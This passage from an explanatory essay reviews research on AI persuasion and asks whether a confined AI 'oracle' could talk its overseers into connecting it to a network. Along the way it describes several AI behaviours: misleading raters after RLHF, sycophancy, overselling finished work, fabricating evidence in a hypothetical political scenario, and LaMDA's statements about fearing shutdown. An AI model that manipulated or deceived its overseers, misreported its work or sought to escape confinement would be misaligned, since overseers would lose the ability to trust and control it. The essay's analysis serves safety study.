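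The states suing OpenAI say that it made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged or failed to discourage violence and suicide. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Arizona's complaint also accuses the chatbot of sometimes discouraging teenagers from confiding in their parents, friends or the authorities.

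OpenAI replied that it had "built industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, but conceded that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and safer settings for teenagers, and said it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, but this is not very reassuring, because the worrying reports concern people who used chatbots far more than most.

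The lawsuits may not settle whether the chatbot caused anyone's illness. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. A state might win by showing that OpenAI misled its customers about a known risk, without proving how a particular person became ill. The private lawsuits are more likely to examine individual histories. Four more people who say that ChatGPT harmed them, or their representatives, filed suits in San Francisco on the same day. The complaints are only accusations so far, but if any of these cases goes to trial, the lawyers may present chat logs and medical records that researchers have rarely been able to study together.

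### One short text and a healthy reader

None of this evidence includes a healthy person who suffered lasting damage from reading one short text. Kyper's patient had epilepsy, the children who watched Pokémon saw flashing light, and the people with chatbot-linked delusions had usually had long conversations, often while they were already ill. An ordinary message can do terrible harm if the reader believes it. A woman may never recover from a letter telling her that her son is dead, but the letter would not harm her if she thought it was a hoax.

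There is some reason to doubt that many texts could injure readers regardless of what they believed. People have read an enormous amount over the centuries, including nonsense, propaganda and ravings. The public learned of the brain's vulnerability to flashing light by accident, through a British television commercial and, four years later, a cartoon. If many short texts had a comparable effect on healthy readers, somebody would probably have printed one by now.

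This argument is weaker against a capable AI system, because it could search among texts that no human would think of writing. Tuckute's program found sentences with unusually strong effects even among those people had already written. But those sentences only increased activity in the language network, and concluding that a sentence could disable its reader would be a large leap that no evidence so far supports. Long conversations are the more pressing worry, because a system can adjust what it writes to the reader's responses. For the pump team, an engineer who stays late every night to talk to the oracle is a greater concern than one who reads a single strange sentence.

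## How persuasive are current AI systems in experiments?

The evidence on persuasion is much stronger than the evidence on illness because persuasion is easier to test in experiments. Researchers can try to change people's minds about housing or taxes, and choose at random who talks to a persuasive chatbot. Since they can't deliberately make people ill with text, they have to study patients who became delusional at home, without random assignment. Most of the evidence on persuasion comes from paid volunteers who spent ten or fifteen minutes typing to an AI system.

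In the usual experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI system instructed to persuade them, and then rate the statement again. A second group has a neutral chat or none at all. This group is necessary because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice, and just thinking about a question may change their answer a little. If average agreement rises from 40 to 54 after the persuasive chats and from 40 to 41 after the neutral ones, the persuasive effect is 13 percentage points.

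A 13-point effect is an average. Everyone may have moved by 13 points, or a quarter of them by 52 while the rest stayed where they were. It doesn't mean that 13% of people changed sides. Some researchers instead report the increase in the share of people who support a policy, which is also given in percentage points but isn't directly comparable.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

One of the largest studies of AI persuasion is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

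Conversations were more persuasive than written messages. A 200-word argument by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 41% further. An oracle that can reply to its readers' doubts is therefore likely to be more persuasive than one that gives a single answer.

Larger models were modestly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's main training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable chatbot, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

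The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to teach a program to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the program scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of openly available models, and it made a small one about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

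That method requires data on how tens of thousands of people responded. An oracle whose only readers are five engineers can't collect that data while confined, though its makers might have trained it on such data beforehand.

The team also tested eight different instructions, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning that relies on long, sympathetic conversation.

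Personalization added very little. The researchers gave some models the person's initial view and reasons, and sometimes their age, gender and politics as well. This information increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average. This is evidence against the popular fear that an AI system will find the one message that persuades a particular person. But a few survey answers reveal little about a person. An oracle that had worked with the same five people for a year would know much more about them, and nobody has measured how much more persuasive that knowledge would make it.

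The number of checkable factual claims a chatbot made best predicted how much it changed people's views. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between the two was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of change. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions produced 22.5 claims per conversation instead of the usual 5.6, and moved people by 15.9 points instead of 9.4. At 0.3 points each, the extra claims would account for about five of the additional 6.5 points.

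### Against champion debaters

These figures don't show whether a skilled person could do as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine.

The strongest group were 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which ten policy issues everybody would argue about, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited professional canvassers from a fundraising firm and the best 87 performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The results, compared with a neutral chat, were as follows:

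| Persuader | Average shift in views (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI at human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

The last figure comes from the first two experiments, and including the third lowers it by about a point. With either figure, the AI systems were clearly more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each human persuader was in the first two experiments, and the highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

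If superhuman persuasion means doing better than the best human persuaders, this result shows it in the weakest sense, at least in typed conversations between strangers. The contest favoured the AI systems, because debaters and canvassers normally speak to people, and here they had to type every message during the conversation without pasting in anything they had prepared. Experienced negotiators, salespeople or a friend might also have done better. The result is still relevant to a confined system, because typed conversation is the means of persuasion it has.

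Coaching did little to make the debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any stage. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about a point, which may have been chance.

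### The quantity of text

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply, which averaged 54 words. The AI systems produced 294 words in less than a second. Over a whole conversation, an AI system wrote roughly 1,900 words and a coached debater wrote fewer than 300.

The researchers therefore tested a slower AI. They made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply and adjusted its instructions daily until its messages were about as long as a debater's. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated zero, with a margin of less than two points either way. When their messages were about the same length, the AI systems argued about as well as a well-prepared champion, and most of their advantage came from writing much more.

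The number of factual claims fell with the word count, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People who talked to the slower AI rated its arguments almost 12 points weaker. They also rated how much they had learned lower by about the same amount, and how well the AI understood them lower by only seven points. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect an advantage for the AI persuaders.

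This is good evidence that quantity matters, but it doesn't show why. The slower AI differed in both length and speed, and a longer message contains more of everything, including sympathy and repetition. Hackenburg and colleagues mention several ways more claims might persuade: each may add a little weight, a long list may be more likely to include the one point a particular reader cares about, or readers may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. An engineer who checks what she reads should be able to resist the last of these, but she would have more trouble with a true point that mattered to her.

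In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found results that fit this account less well. They tested seven models on 19,145 people, using two issues, the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants, and measured how many more people supported the chatbot's side afterwards. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points on average, while a short video by a human advocate raised it by 13.5.

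The models differed quite a lot. In the second of two experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added about 19 points, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 about 15 each, and Grok 4 about 12. The order was the same on both issues. All of these models are now out of date, but the differences mean that we can learn little about one system from a safety test on another, even if the two are about equally capable in other ways.

Instructing models to use facts and evidence made some more persuasive and others less. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose from 17 points to 20, while GPT-5's fell from 20 to 11. Conversations that relied heavily on sources and numbers were no more persuasive than the rest. Conversations in which the chatbot suggested some action, such as phoning a politician, were considerably more persuasive. But a chatbot may make such suggestions because the person already seems convinced, so they could be a result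 of persuasion rather than a cause.

These findings cast doubt on whether facts are always the most persuasive approach. They are less of a problem for the experiment with the slower AI, because Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the evidence was instead of counting claims, and a chatbot can make thirty claims without naming a source. For someone guarding a confined AI, the length of its messages is probably a better guide than their style to how persuasive they are.

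### Readers rarely noticed false claims

The accuracy of an AI system's claims matters if people are more likely to change their minds when they read more of them. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the claims were broadly accurate. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use information, and 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions were wrong.

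The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that an honest system can be almost as persuasive as a dishonest one. It also means that checking every fact would not make a persuasive system harmless.

The people in the 2026 experiments were very bad at noticing inaccuracy. Afterwards they rated whether their partner had lied or made things up, and these ratings had almost no correlation (0.05) with the actual share of false claims. False claims were linked to a feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as true claims were.

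The participants in these experiments were reading quickly and had no particular reason to check anything. The pump engineers could look up a claim or test it on a spare pump. But they shouldn't rely on a feeling that the oracle is being honest, because that feeling was almost no help to the participants.

### Donations, and what remains months later

The last of the 2026 experiments measured whether people would give away money, rather than just move a slider on a survey. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to a professional canvasser, or to a chatbot about something unrelated. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £820,000 for the charity over seven years.

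Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave, gave more. So the effect extends to behavior as well as stated opinions. But giving away part of an unexpected pound is an easy decision, and it helps a cause that few people object to.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated the political issues a second time, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when people received another £1 about four and a half months later.

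In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two results are consistent with a change that fades over several months, though they come from different models and issues. They also make it unlikely that people were only saying what the researchers wanted to hear, since few would remember to do so half a year later.

This decay matters to politicians who want votes in a distant election, but it protects a gatekeeper much less, because she only has to agree once. If the head of the pump team orders a network connection on Tuesday, it may not help that she returns to her old view by Christmas. The decay helps her only if something makes her wait, and judging by the one-month result, a few days would not remove most of the effect.

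### Eight weeks of hints

All of these experiments paid people to talk with a persuader about its subject. In everyday life, people ask chatbots about things like recipes and spreadsheets. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change opinions under these more ordinary conditions.

Researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 people entered the main experiment. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to do so briefly, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot.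 At the end, 632 of these people were assigned to have a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued with them about basic income.

Eight weeks of hints moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a five-point scale of agreement, the hints moved opinions by a twentieth of a step and the conversation by half a step. In a vote on the policy, the open conversation would have shifted about 21% of votes and the hints about 1%, a result too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

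The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade people. The researchers chose basic income because it is relevant to jobs, money and automation, yet the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen the subject mentioned. The researchers then added an economic story to everybody's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the people with the covert chatbot still never saw basic income mentioned. A more divisive issue would have given it even fewer chances, since abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

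But missed opportunities explain only part of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who encountered the chatbot's argument by about 51 percentage points. If each of those people had changed their views as much as people did after an open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, five times the observed effect. The estimated effect on people who encountered the argument was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many conversations containing the argument, but their views changed no more than other people's.

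The hints were also short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences about basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Few people had more than a handful of such conversations, so most read very little of the case for or against the policy over the eight weeks. In that wider sense, exposure was the limiting factor. A chatbot with less restrained instructions could have said more, but users might have noticed. Even with the restrained instructions, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

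Velez and colleagues conclude that the usual experiments probably overstate how far chatbots can sway voters. This seems right for a company that wants to influence millions of people who came to its chatbot for something else, but a confined system is in a very different position.

### What carries over to a gatekeeper

Overseers have to read what the system writes because that is their job, and they can't avoid a long answer as easily as a voter can close a chat window. The pump team's oracle can also bring up its network connection every time the engineers ask how to install a repair, even if nobody else has mentioned it. In these respects, the experiments with open conversations are a better guide to a boxed system than the eight weeks of hints.

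These experiments also involve people who hadn't prepared for an argument. Two recent studies tested the effect of warning readers. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short notice before the chat, warning that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue. The notice reduced the change in people's views by 48%. Also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take didn't seem to protect them any further.

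*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether telling people more about a chatbot changes how much it persuades them. All 1,500 participants, who were British adults, knew that the chatbot was working for a campaign. Those who were told nothing more moved by 12.6 points. A prominent label saying that the content came from an AI made no difference, probably because nearly everyone had already realized that. Participants who could read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, moved by 6.3 points.

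Readers who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, and how, still seem to change their views about half as much as readers who don't. Neither study included a group that had a neutral chat, so some of that change may have nothing to do with the chatbot. The evidence that warnings help is much clearer, because participants were randomly assigned to receive them.

The pump engineers have a better warning than any of these people had. They know about the danger long before the conversation starts, since it is why the oracle is in a locked room. But the oracle's repairs have worked, which gives the engineers a reason to trust it that the volunteers lacked. After several months of good repairs, the warning may feel like a formality. Neither study tested whether a warning still works after people have seen it many times.

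Knowing the subject may help a little. In the first two experiments with the debaters, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The difference is small, and a survey question about familiarity with a policy is a poor measure of professional knowledge. The pump engineers know a great deal about pumps but may know much less about how a clever program could misuse a network connection.

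It is also unclear how a change of opinion relates to a decision. Suppose the head of the team rates the idea of connecting the oracle at 5 out of 100. A shift of 14 points would take her to 19, and she would still refuse. If a warning halved the effect, she would end up at 12. On these figures, an average gatekeeper who starts out firmly opposed is fairly safe from a single conversation.

Some people's views changed far more than the averages suggest. Nearly half of those who initially opposed a policy changed sides after talking to an AI. Most of them had probably never had to defend their view, and nobody had made them responsible for it. An overseer who has promised her colleagues to keep an AI confined has more to lose by giving in. But she may have hundreds of conversations with it, and no study has established whether their effects add up or fade between conversations.

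A few experiments have given people something to lose. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people earned money for correct answers to a quiz and knew that their partner "may or may not be helpful". They chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trying to mislead them and 35% of the time when a paid human was. Some of them would have got the question wrong without being misled. The AI became less persuasive as the quiz went on, unlike the human partners, which suggests that its readers were learning to be careful.

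People may not learn to distrust an unreliable assistant if nobody tells them the right answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment without such feedback, in which an assistant that was wrong every time still persuaded people in 48% of cases. An engineer can quickly test an oracle's advice about a repair, but she can't find out whether the oracle is safe to release until she has released it.

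An AI's persuasiveness also depends on the setting. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in people's beliefs and their willingness to commit small amounts of money. The AI's success varied between countries and between public policy, finance and health. It did not reliably succeed more often when it used more manipulative tactics. The researchers advise testing for manipulation in the setting where people will use a system. None of the settings they studied resembles a confined AI talking to a gatekeeper.

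*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a gatekeeper's situation. An AI assistant with a hidden goal achieved that goal 65% of the time with people who received no warning about it. But the people were role-playing their decisions, one of which was about access to a user's files, and had no real stakes in them.

No published experiment seems to have tested readers who are professionally responsible for a decision, know that the system may be trying to influence them, and would suffer real consequences if they gave in. Results on these conditions separately suggest that such readers would be harder to persuade than the volunteers, but give no reason to think they would be immune. The experiments also can't settle Yudkowsky's claim that a sufficiently advanced mind could take over a human one through a text terminal, because none of them tested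 a system anything like the one he had in mind.

A better test could use a harmless AI system. A hospital, for example, could have the system try to talk its engineers into making a forbidden network connection at some point over several months, much as companies already send their own employees fake phishing emails to see who gives away a password. The engineers would know that an attempt might come, and they would be subject to the usual disciplinary rules if they agreed. The result would still apply only to that system and those engineers, but it would be better evidence of how gatekeepers behave than more conversations about the minimum wage.

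## Are the people who check AI output misled by it?

A mock attack on the hospital's engineers would show whether an AI system could argue them into doing something forbidden. It would show much less about how they check its work on an ordinary day, when one of them approves the oracle's latest repair after a quick look because the last forty were fine. The oracle hasn't argued him into this; he trusts it because it is usually right, and without that trust he would be a slower and probably a worse engineer.

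### The trusted adviser

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum essay, predicts that when an AI is very capable, it will be "completely in your interest to trust what the AI says". The danger is then that you won't notice the one false claim among many true ones, or won't bother to look into it. The author therefore argues that people are wrong to imagine a persuasive AI as a salesman working on a reluctant customer.

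In the essay's main example, an AI wants a busy politician to believe, falsely, that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. The politician once ignored the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI warns him about the adviser. His chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think-tank report makes the man's past advice look bad, and angry emails arrive from voters. The AI fabricated the report and some of the emails. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI shows him the weakest counterarguments available.

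The author lists what shapes people's beliefs, including a source's past record, the opinions of colleagues and authorities, repetition, self-interest and evidence. A capable AI could use nearly all of these to promote any belief. A person's determination to find out the truth is the hardest to exploit, but the author doubts that most officials will make the effort.

The incentive to trust an oracle can be strong. Suppose a question about the pumps has two possible answers. The oracle is right 99% of the time, an engineer is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the oracle is right in 96% of cases. After a year of this, colleagues could fairly call the engineer stubborn if she always backed her own judgement.

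But this calculation assumes that the oracle's mistakes are accidental. If the oracle's goal were to get the team to accept one particular falsehood, it would have good reason to be accurate about everything else. Its excellent record would then be little evidence that the one answer that mattered was true.

The essay replies to three objections. One is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for it to influence them. The author answers with examples such as the Pentagon's plans to put leading models on its networks. This objection hardly matters for a boxed system, because its owners built it to consult it. Another objection is that people resist claims they have reasons not to believe. The author replies that the AI can usually frame a claim to fit what people already think, and that their reasons to trust the AI don't depend on the particular claim.

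The remaining objection is that somebody will expose the lie. The author answers that people often keep false beliefs despite correction, and mentions the tobacco executives who kept saying that smoking was safe. This is a poor example, because the executives had a lot of money at stake and may not have believed what they said. The author argues more convincingly that an AI that filters and summarizes what a politician reads can keep the correction from reaching him, or present it unfairly.

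One reader of the essay objected that politicians already depend on technical advisers who exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and democracies have survived. The author replied that a human adviser can't influence so many decision makers at once, and that until now politicians have done most of the thinking about whom to believe. The reader accepted that the temptation to defer to a much more capable AI would be strong, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it.

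The reader is right about the word, and it affects what people should do, because a warning about clever rhetoric won't help someone who defers to an adviser because it is competent. The pump team is better placed than the politician in one respect, since its oracle can't write think-tank reports or send emails and the engineers can consult the manufacturer, but the oracle can build up just as good a record.

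Jones and colleagues tested how an AI adviser's track record affects whether people accept its answers. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with the adviser and learned the correct answer after each conversation. Depending on the student, the adviser was right about all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. It persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong.

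The adviser that had answered the first four questions correctly was sometimes wrong about the fifth, and 23 of the 24 students who received its false answer accepted it. They had little reason to resist, because the researchers had chosen questions the students felt unsure about and nothing depended on the answers. Even so, the adviser's record raised acceptance well above the roughly 40% who would have switched by chance. A later experiment found that AI advisers gained more from a good record than human advisers did.

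The students who had the worst adviser noticed that it was often wrong, but couldn't tell why. They thought it about equally likely that the adviser was making mistakes and that somebody had told it to mislead them. The engineers might have the same difficulty if one of the oracle's repairs failed.

### How training on approval can reward convincing text

The way developers train an AI adviser can make it mislead people even if it has no secret aim to do so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The reward model then scores new answers from the language model, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This rewards answers that raters would probably approve, which are the correct answers only as long as raters can recognize them.

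Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so that they approve 65% of its answers overall. If the model starts to support its wrong answers with invented quotations, and raters then approve 65% of those wrong answers, its overall approval rises to 77.5%. Without the quotations, it would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to 75% to get the same approval. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why training might favour the quotations, particularly when the questions are hard.

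*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two small models. One answered questions about long passages, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote short programs, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. RLHF made the judges approve more of the models' output, but the models' accuracy barely improved.

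To see whether wrong answers had become more convincing, the researchers compared cases that a model got wrong both before and after the training. The share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For the reading questions, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a second.

The judges worked at least as hard after the model was trained. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students wrote slightly more tests for the programs produced after training. But the model had become better at inventing statistics, and it no longer switched partway from defending one answer to defending the other. The faulty programs had become harder to read, so the students relied on their own simple tests, which the programs passed. The pump engineers also test the oracle's repairs, and might make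 the same mistake if they only try the obvious cases.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the setup. According to their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, training cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model didn't see the passage at all. The language model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

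The critics rebuilt one version of the experiment with a newer model and complete passages. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the misleading pattern disappeared. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges. They agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Wen's team told them it had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because real raters don't have time to read everything either.

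The original percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. But they do show that careful readers can become worse at spotting errors when a system has learned to please a badly informed judge. Together, the two experiments suggest that the risk is greatest on questions that neither the model nor the rater can settle. Oracles will probably get many such questions, since people will build them to learn things they don't already know.

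### The GPT-4o update

The over-agreeable version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 came from commercial training rather than an artificial experiment. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it got past the company's checks. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

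OpenAI thinks that training on users' ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It chose the users' approval, and later called this the wrong decision.

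User approval had influenced the model's training and was then part of the evidence for releasing it. A model that had learned to please people was bound to do well on a test of whether people were pleased. The experts came closest to catching the fault, but they couldn't measure it, and their managers had favorable numbers.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". But nobody has shown that the model had a goal in the sense of a plan, and its fault was obvious enough for the public to notice within days. A model that was slightly too reassuring about faulty software might have stayed in use much longer.

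Newer AI systems may mislead the people who check their work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. Most of these failures happen on large or difficult tasks, which also take the longest to check. This account is based on one person's experience of working with such systems and doesn't measure how often the failures happen.

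### What checkers catch and what they miss

Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on how well people resist wrong answers from an AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the researchers chose questions that the AI would usually get wrong. Participants could decline to answer and had an incentive to be accurate. When AI advice was available, almost nobody admitted to not knowing. Participants also gave more wrong answers and felt more confident about them.

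*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions about which an AI was unsure. The AI got 76 wrong, and on those, people who saw its answers adopted the wrong one more often than not. Another group worked through smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers directly. They seemed less likely to over-rely on the AI, but they scored 25 points lower on the questions it had got right.

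Both experiments focused on questions the AI was likely to get wrong, so they don't show how often people are misled in everyday use. They are more relevant to a system that chooses when to give a wrong answer.

Other checkers did much better. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to check whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which is a ruling a court can make when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. They followed some bad recommendations but caught most, and the errors the assistant helped them avoid outweighed the errors it caused. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams that had the right answer let an AI talk them out of it only 1.7% of the time.

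The reviewers could probably compare each recommendation with the case in front of them, and the quiz teams already knew a lot. Someone without a case to compare or prior knowledge has only the answer itself to go on, and a well-written wrong answer looks much like a right one. The pump engineers can check an answer about how a pump behaves, but they have only the answer to go on when they ask the oracle what would happen if they connected it to the network.

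### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

A tester can also become attached to a system. In 2021, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing whether LaMDA, a conversational language model, would produce discriminatory or hateful speech. During months of conversation he came to believe that it was a person with feelings. LaMDA's replies included statements that it was afraid of being switched off and that this would be like death.

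In 2022 Lemoine presented his case to Google's managers, who investigated and rejected it. He invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, spoke to the *Washington Post* and published an edited transcript of the conversations. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

Lemoine was an overseer, since Google employed him to look for faults in the system's output. He knew it was a language model, yet he gave up his job for it, which was more than the little money and pride that gatekeepers risked in the AI-box games. So technical knowledge and real stakes don't reliably prevent a tester from taking a system's side.

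The case is much weaker evidence that an AI system can recruit people on purpose. Nobody has shown that LaMDA planned to win Lemoine over. It had learned from human conversation, in which people often say that they have feelings and fear death. In the published transcript, Lemoine raised the subject by telling LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and it agreed. LaMDA may have been repeating his own suggestion back to him. He also said that his belief came from his religion, not from a scientific test.

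Google said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made claims like Lemoine's. This suggests that most testers would not react as he did, but in a company with hundreds of testers, one who does may be enough to cause trouble. In this case the trouble was limited. Lemoine never released LaMDA, and his managers, who had not spent months talking to it as he had, were able to overrule him.

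### A second AI on the other side

If people trust one adviser too much, an obvious remedy is to add another that disagrees. In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a false claim will be easier to expose than to defend. In the case from the first section, the pump oracle did not mention that the engineers could protect patients by switching off the pumps' radio. A second system trying to win the argument against a network connection would have a strong reason to mention it.

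Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that when people did the arguing, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. When AI systems did the arguing, debate brought no gain, with judges right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after consultancy. This was partly because the AI systems were bad at finding useful quotations and kept repeating the ones they had.

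Better models produced a better result two years later. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. They gave an initial answer, went through three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI adviser, and then answered again. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

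The single adviser did the most damage when it contradicted someone who had been right. In 51% of those sessions, the person gave up the correct answer. People showed some discernment, since a correct adviser persuaded a larger share, 75%, of those who had been wrong. These are still poor odds for anyone who can't tell beforehand which kind of adviser they have.

Debate had a clear advantage over a single adviser only for people with mainstream views, who were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate. Sceptics improved almost as much with one adviser as with a debate, and the 4.7-point difference may have been chance. Both methods left people overconfident, though debate less so. After a debate, people were still wrong about 30% of the time.

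*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a larger improvement from a lower starting point. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with a single adviser it was about 50%. The benefit seems real, but more than four in ten judgements were still wrong after debate. A gatekeeper would want a much lower error rate for a decision she can't reverse.

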